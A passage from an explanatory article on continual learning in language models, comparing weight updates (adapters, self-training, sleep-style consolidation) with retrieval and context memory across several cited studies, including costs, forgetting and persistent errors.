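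Whenever a fast block is due for an update, the model stops taking input and "sleeps". So a schedule sets off the sleep, although a provider could presumably arrange for it to fall between sessions. The first stage moves knowledge to the next slower block:

1. The program computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slower block.
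3. It trains only those new weights, until the model with the updated fast block predicts the same text as the model did before the update. The loss is a divergence between the two sets of predictions, as in context distillation, plus a reward for continuing a text the way the old model would.
4. It applies the fast block's update and clears the small additions that earlier sleeps had made to that block.

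The second stage, "dreaming", extends SEAL. The model writes training texts, and the program keeps the most promising ones and a few at random. It then rewards those that improve a copy of the model trained on them. While the model writes, it switches on randomly chosen parts of the network unrelated to the subject, to encourage unusual combinations.

On SEAL's test with single passages, the full system scored 48.9%, SEAL 46.7% and the untrained model 31.9%. With 200 passages, the full system scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%. Without dreaming, the full system's scores dropped to 35.7% and 36.2%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from self-written training text, which SEAL already used. On the eight puzzles, the sleep framework succeeded in 80% of attempts instead of 72.5%, but that is a difference of only three successes (32 against 29) in 40 attempts.

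A test on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, gives better support for the first stage. A model had to learn to translate both, one after the other. With ordinary context memory, it lost most of what it had gained. With three levels of consolidation, it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. With either cartridges or ordinary fine-tuning, it lost at least one language so badly that it did worse on that language than with context memory.

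### Forgetting after many updates

Temporary weights avoid long-term forgetting because the system discards them. For lasting updates, the evidence covers only short sequences. Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on eight passages in a row and tested it on the earlier ones after each step. Accuracy on those passages fell gradually. A firm that corrected one handbook page a day would exceed eight updates in nine days.

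Using a larger model may not be enough to prevent forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting from repeated fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also cite work suggesting that part of the measured loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer responds to the task correctly. Freezing the lower layers largely prevented this recoverable loss.

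The sleep framework offers the most direct solution, which is to write new knowledge into new weights and leave the old ones unchanged. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including the new weights in the model from the start and keeping them switched off until they are needed during a sleep, so the supply is finite. Their tests go up to two languages or 150 categories of customer request, far less than years of daily use would require.

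### Mistakes that stay

Next-token training on a text makes a model more likely to produce it, whether or not it is true. If a customer wrongly insists that the firm has always allowed 90 days for returns, a model that trains on its conversations will learn the claim. A Titans-style memory might store it more strongly than the correct rule, because an unexpected value produces a larger gradient. If the weights are temporary, the next reset removes the error.

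In SEAL the error stays, and the model can add errors of its own. The reward measures only how well the adapted model answers the practice questions, so a false statement in the list doesn't lower the reward if no question touches on it. When SEAL trains on a new passage after its practice, there are no questions for that passage at all. Dreaming has the same weakness, and it adds risk by deliberately mixing in unrelated material. Keeping each update in its own adapter would let the firm remove a bad one, provided someone noticed it and later updates didn't build on it.

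### What it costs to give each user different weights

A server usually reads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to many users' tokens together, which doesn't work if the weights differ between users. According to AI Central, this is one reason methods like InfiniteICL are awkward in production, and the main attraction of the artificial tokens in Latent Context Compilation is that they leave the shared weights unchanged.

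Tandon and colleagues' method changes 88 million of a model's 760 million weights, or about 12%. At 2 bytes each, that is 176 MB per user. At the same share, a model the size of Llama 3 70B would need 16 GB per user, and an H100 holding nothing else could fit the private weights of four users. Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes 16 GB for 50,000 tokens, so for longer texts the private weights would be smaller than the cache. However, DeepSeek's newest cache would hold 18 million tokens in 16 GB, and it keeps the exact details.

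Small adapters take up far less room, but they need training. One SEAL trial, which includes training on a passage and testing the result, took 30 to 45 seconds on a machine with two H100s. At 30 seconds each, one update a day for 100 million users would keep about 35,000 such machines busy around the clock. A live system could skip the testing, but it would have more to learn than one short passage, and SEAL's model was small. The sleep framework's steps take about four times as much compute as those of ordinary fine-tuning, but Behrouz and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics.

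### Do any products work this way?

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models are much larger. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a 2026 survey concluded that current methods for continual learning work in limited settings but do not yet allow smooth learning across tasks and over time.

As of late 2026, no widely used product appears to update its weights for individual users. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, announced on October 27, 2026, says that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Google has a reason to stress this because it is presenting an alternative, but as one of the largest providers it is also well placed to know. No commercial product is based on InfiniteICL, according to AI Central, and companies have handled long sessions by compaction instead. OpenAI's version returns the compressed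 history in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request.

The closest exceptions are Cursor's model, which all its users share, and Engram's team models. When an ordinary chatbot mentions something a user told it last month, a program probably saved the remark, or a summary of it, and put the text back into the model's input.

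## Tests that compare context and weights directly

Much of the evidence on adapters and self-updating models comes from teams testing their own designs. Other researchers have given a model the same knowledge in its context and through training to see which works better. Their results conflict, mostly because they asked models to learn different things and trained them in different ways.

### Factual questions in 2023

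An early comparison by Microsoft researchers came out strongly for retrieval. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each model either received passages found by a search, or continued its training on the same passages with the ordinary next-token loss. In one version, the training text also included ten paraphrases of each passage. The percentages of correct answers were:

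| Model | No new knowledge | Retrieval | Trained on passages | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on paraphrases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the plain passages barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 much worse. Training on paraphrases helped all three, but the results were still far behind those from retrieval. The trained models also did worse with retrieval than the original models, so training apparently damaged their ability to use a passage.

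The researchers ran a similar test on five subjects from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Much of this material was probably already in the models' training data. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by only a few points.

The current-events test favored retrieval in two ways. GPT-4 wrote very specific questions from the same passages the search covered, so the right passage was easy to find. Ten paraphrases are also far fewer than the roughly 1,000 exposures per fact that Allen-Zhu and Li needed to fill a model's capacity.

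### Drawing conclusions from the same text

Ovadia and colleagues mostly asked about facts that a passage states outright. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what a model can infer from such facts. They either put a whole training set into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no retrieval step that could fail, or fine-tuned the model on it. The facts were about invented people or nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know them.

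The reversal curse appeared again with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. On reversed questions, the model scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning and almost perfectly with the facts in context. The gap was smaller on 69 simple syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The fine-tuned model beat chance on these, perhaps because a model can link troff to yomp by association alone. But association gives the wrong answer for most other forms of syllogism, and the model did much better overall with the information in context.

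For a larger, handbook-like test, the researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real names with nonsense words. Putting the articles in context still worked better than fine-tuning on them, but the fine-tuned models now got some reversals right. Related sentences probably helped, since a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to connect eagles with birds. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, neither method did well on inferences from that fact.

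Lampinen and colleagues then used context to improve training. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also had it read each document alongside the rest of the collection and write down what followed from them together. Fine-tuning on this extra text closed the gap and in many cases did better than context. So part of the advantage of context is reasoning that the model does while reading, and a firm can have the model do that reasoning once, before training, instead of at every question.

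The comparison wasn't quite equal on the largest sets, where the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents into the context because the model did worse with longer inputs. The documents repeated many facts, so this left out less information than it sounds, but the trained model was still trained on more text. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and newer ones handle long inputs much better.

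### Facts that change

Neither study changed a fact after teaching it. For *RAG or Learning?*, presented at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. By their list, the world's richest person changed six times in that period. They chose models whose training data ended in 2023 so that all these facts would be new to the models.

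The questions covered five kinds of knowledge: facts from before 2024, a new fact at one date, new facts at several dates (everyone who was richest at some point in 2024), new facts about several subjects, and common sense. Llama 3.1 8B answered these percentages correctly:

| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
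| ROME edits | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| LoRA adapter | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| One search | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 45.4 |
| Repeated searches | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.2 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

The adapter learned single dated facts nearly as well as a search could find them, but it almost never produced a complete list across several dates. It also lowered the model's scores by 11 points on older facts and 5 on common sense. On every kind of question, the model did worse after a ROME update than with no update.

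Retrieval hurt performance on questions about the past even more than training did. The store held nothing from before 2024, so a search for the richest person in 2014 could return only the richest people of 2024 and 2025, and the model usually answered with one of those names. GPT-4o's score on these questions fell from 61.3% to 9.9%. The firm's chatbot could make the same mistake if someone overwrites the refund page and a customer then asks which rule applied to a coat she bought last year.

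Chronos, the researchers' own system, prioritizes facts dated near the period in question, arranges them on a timeline, and prompts the model to add facts about earlier years from its weights. Without that last step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. Chronos therefore does well by combining the changes found through search with the model's knowledge of what came before.

The test has some weak points. Liu and colleagues tried the weight-based methods only on the 8-billion-parameter model. The store held clean, dated one-line facts, which are far easier to search than a firm's documents. Judging from the percentages, only 59 questions were about several subjects, and a single search beat the adapter by four questions on those.

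### A pre-registered robot study

Advocates of weight-based memory expect training to matter most for skill, so a robot is a good test. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a study from Nikon's American research company, uses one. Unusually, Tu pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses, comparisons and statistical tests before training any model, so he couldn't pick out whichever comparison came out best.

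A simulated robot arm had to bring its hand within 5 cm of a colored cube. The open model Gemma-4-31B looked at a camera image, reasoned about it and named a point to move to, for up to 40 rounds. The study worked like this:

1. A "teacher" version of Gemma wrote a short lesson after each attempt. At the start of a new attempt, a program found the most similar earlier ones and put their lessons, outcomes and first camera images into the input.
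2. Tu trained four rank-16 LoRA adapters for the same Gemma model on the teacher's behavior, using 992 good rounds as examples to imitate and 1,799 bad ones as examples to avoid. All four learned the teacher's moves. They differed in whether the training text also contained the teacher's reasoning and the gist of the lessons it had read.
3. Each adapter then attempted 100 episodes with no lessons in the input, starting from the same 100 positions.
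4. Tu took one of the adapters, left its weights unchanged, and ran the 100 episodes again with lessons from a frozen copy of the teacher's store, which held 547 attempts. He later did the same with the other adapters and with the plain model.

The table shows successes in 100 episodes. The 22 for the plain model comes from a separate run with other starting positions.

| What the adapter learned | No lessons in the input | Lessons in the input |
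|---|---|---|
| Moves | 25 | 53 |
| Moves and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Moves and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Moves, reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |
| Nothing (no adapter) | 22 | 48 |

The main registered test compared the adapter trained on everything with the one trained only on moves, both without lessons in the input. The difference was 1 point, 26 against 25. To judge whether such a gap could be chance, Tu used

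z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is their average and n is the 100 episodes in each group. Here z is 0.16. Tu had required about 2.33, a value that chance alone exceeds in either direction only 2% of the time.

Attaching the lessons to fixed weights raised success by 34 points, from 15% to 49% (z = 5.15). Tu calls this result exploratory because it wasn't among the registered tests, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The registered test compared the same 49% with the 26% reached by the adapter trained on everything. That 23-point gap (z = 3.36) passed a stricter significance threshold of 1%. It slightly understates the effect of the lessons because the two groups also had different adapters.

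The 1-point result doesn't show that training adds nothing, because the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −11 to +13 points. Tu had planned to look for a 10-point effect, but at these success rates a gap had to reach about 14 points to count. He calls this a design flaw, and he withdraws the claim that training can move the memory into the weights but doesn't declare it refuted.

Tu registered the later runs before starting them but after seeing the first results. He expected the plain model with lessons to score lower than the trained one, and the gap would have measured the adapter's contribution. The plain model scored 48 and the trained one 49. The adapters therefore added nothing detectable once the lessons were in the input, although a contribution of up to 15 points would still fit the data.

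### The average correction and the specific one

To find out what the adapters had learned, Tu looked at the first move of each episode. Without memory, the teacher aimed an average of 23.5 grid units to one side of the hand's starting position (a unit is 4.5 mm). With lessons, in its later attempts, it aimed an average of 15.8 units to that side. All four adapters averaged between 15.8 and 18.2, even the one trained on moves alone. They had learned the teacher's corrected average and applied it in much the same way everywhere.

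When the lessons were in the input, the average fell to 7.1 units, but the first moves varied more between episodes and tended to match the correction each episode needed, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.49. No adapter's first moves showed this match without the lessons.

From this, Tu proposes the rule that weights learn the correction that is right on average, and context supplies the correction that depends on the situation. Suppose half of the episodes need a correction of 2 cm and half need 12 cm. A model that has learned only the average corrects by 7 cm and is always 5 cm off, but with a lesson from a similar attempt in its context, it can identify which case it is in. Similarly, a chatbot might learn from training that the return period is 45 days and still miss the exception for sale items.

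The rule is too strong for weights in general, because ordinary training teaches models to respond differently to different inputs. Tu limits it to his own recipe, which used a small adapter and made one pass through the data in each of two training stages. More data or a bigger adapter might have captured the specific corrections, but he tried neither. By the third move, two of the adapters did make corrections that resembled those of the model with lessons. This could be a trace of situation-specific learning, or the corrections could be similar only because the adapters and the model with lessons were responding to the same cube.

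A second, harder task gave a much weaker result. The teacher had to reach two targets with two arms and ended with both in place only once in 100 attempts, so Tu switched to scoring a single arm before he trained any model. Lessons raised the success of fixed weights by 6 points, from 14 to 20, which was not significant. The store held 100 attempts instead of 547, and only about 28 were successes for the scored arm. The gains came almost entirely from episodes that began close to the target. Lessons entered the input only at the start of an episode, so they could not correct the arm's course later.

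The study covers only reaching tasks in a simulator, and the same setup failed completely at grasping and pushing objects. Lessons always came with images, so either could have produced the gains. A timer in the simulator reset long episodes without the controlling program detecting it. When Tu counted only successes before the reset, the gains from lessons were 36 and 29 points instead of 34 and 23. The adapters also didn't make the robot much faster. It took 11.2 seconds per step without lessons and 13.7 with them.

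### Which experience belongs where

Tu cites a study of agents that operate phone apps, in which lessons worked slightly better in the weights than in the prompt. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, split an agent's practice record into four kinds of item. Each item became either a note that a program added to the prompt when it seemed relevant or a training example for a LoRA adapter. They compared both routes on the same new tasks, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

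They also measured two properties of each kind of item before any training. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in which the item comes up again. State dependence, scored from 0 to 1, is how much the item's usefulness depends on the app being in the same state as when the agent recorded it.

| Item | Recurrence | State dependence | Weights minus context, in points of success |
|---|---|---|---|
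| Locator (where the search field is) | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lesson (an action that failed and the one that then worked) | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State fact (what must be true before a tap works) | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedure (a sequence of taps that does part of a task) | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Wu and colleagues turned this into a formula, in which a positive score means that the item belongs in the weights:

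score = 11.3 × recurrence − 5.7 × state dependence − 1.3

Locators score 2.5 and procedures −4.5. The formula, fitted on two model families and applied to the third, picked the better place, context or weights, in all 24 combinations of item, model and test environment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every family put the four kinds of item in nearly the same positions, so the formula had to separate only four points. A better check split lessons and state facts into items that recur often and items that seldom do. The formula assigned the two groups to opposite places, correctly for all three models.

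The models did best when each kind of item was stored where it worked better, in context or in the weights. On a simulated phone, the three models completed 19% of tasks on average without stored experience, 28.5% with everything in context, 28.0% with everything in the weights and 33.2% with the items divided. Training on whole recorded sessions added less than one percentage point.

State dependence resembles Tu's distinction between the average and the specific correction, and both studies found that context handles the specific correction better. The lessons in the phone study did slightly better in the weights, though the difference was often within the range of chance. Tu suggests that they did better because they held in any situation. The figures give that explanation little support, since lessons depended on the state of the app almost as much as state facts did. Lessons differed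 from state facts mainly in recurring more often.

The gain from training depends heavily on how often the training data repeats an item. Copying each procedure eight times into the data raised that gain from 1.0 to 4.4 points, close to the 5.2-point gain from notes.

Wu and colleagues also tested outdated weights by training agents on one version of a set of apps and testing them on the next. The outdated weights lowered success by 8.4 points, while notes about the new version raised it by 3.3. Agents with both did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than agents with the notes alone. If the firm trained its chatbot on the 30-day rule and later corrected only the page, the old weights could undo part of the correction in the same way.

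Notes also helped a model other than the one that wrote them. Procedures recorded by an 8-billion-parameter model raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by 3.2 points when supplied as notes, but lowered it by 1.4 points when used as training data.

### Where training did better

Fine-tuning usually beats retrieval at predicting what an environment will do next. In *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed five actions, a second model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the action with the most promising prediction. The second model had either been trained on recorded examples of situations, actions and results, or been given the five most similar examples in its input.

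Fine-tuning earned the agent more reward than retrieval in 15 of 20 combinations of model and environment. The gap was largest in a simulated online shop, where Llama 3 8B earned 49% of the reward available with perfect predictions when fine-tuned and 24% with retrieval. Many of the other gaps were tiny. In 9 of the 20 combinations, at least one of the two methods did worse than a model with no stored experience or just a few random examples. Retrieval did better with all four models in Chameleon, a word game that involves bluffing.

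Retrieval needed far less data in two of the environments, where it came close to its best with 40 recorded examples. Fine-tuning scored almost nothing there until it had about 80, and then kept improving. The search also ranked examples poorly. When Ashok and colleagues tried each of the 20 most similar examples, the one that led to the most accurate prediction was among the top five at most 70% of the time.

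Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, found no single best method among 11 ways of storing an agent's memory, including an adapter. With Qwen3-32B, the adapter scored 40 out of 100 on questions about long conversations, against 68 for a graph of linked facts. It completed 29.9% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, close to the best method's 32.1% and above the 22.4% of an agent with no memory. But with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the adapter came last on these tasks, at 3.0%.

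Retrieving more entries helped with questions about conversations, but on the household tasks, retrieving five entries instead of one lowered the best method's success by about 7 points. In those tasks, the agent mostly needs to attend to the room it is in.

### Why the results differ

The type of question explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Each question about current events can be answered from one passage, so a search that finds the passage has nearly solved the problem. In contrast, a single recorded click doesn't show how an online shop works. Training can draw on hundreds of examples that illustrate the same few rules, while a prompt with five examples contains only a small part of that evidence. The adapter in Huang and colleagues' study fits this pattern, at least with the larger model.

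The tests also used different fine-tuning methods. Changing only the training text took Lampinen and colleagues' model from answering almost no reversed questions correctly to answering nearly all of them, and repetition closed most of the gap for phone procedures. A poor result for weights therefore often reflects a weak training method. This is probably true of Ovadia and colleagues' training on plain passages, and it may be true of Tu's adapters.

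Where retrieval won, finding the right text was mostly easy. Lampinen and colleagues used no search at all, and Tu's store contained hundreds of attempts at the task he was testing. Retrieval's advantage shrank on Tu's second task, where the store held less, and retrieval lost when Liu and colleagues asked about years their store didn't cover. Giving a model notes for the wrong tasks can even be worse than giving it none. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent scored 0.775 with no new notes, 0.713 when a program gave it the same note for every task, and 0.816 when it received the note only for the type of task that had produced it.

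The number of facts should also matter, but none of these studies tested as many as the handbook's 100,000. A small collection fits entirely in the input, so a comparison using one leaves out the search that a large collection would need. A large collection is also harder to train into the weights. Among the document adapters, for instance, a single adapter for 380 earnings reports did very badly.

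The studies disagree about combining the two methods. Ovadia and colleagues found that training made retrieval less useful, while Ashok and colleagues got their best results in 17 of 20 combinations from a trained model that also used retrieval. This is probably because Ashok and colleagues put retrieved examples into the input during training, so the model practiced using them, while Ovadia and colleagues trained on passages alone and added retrieval only afterwards. A firm that wants both should probably train its model on questions that come with retrieved pages, including some pages that don't contain the answer.
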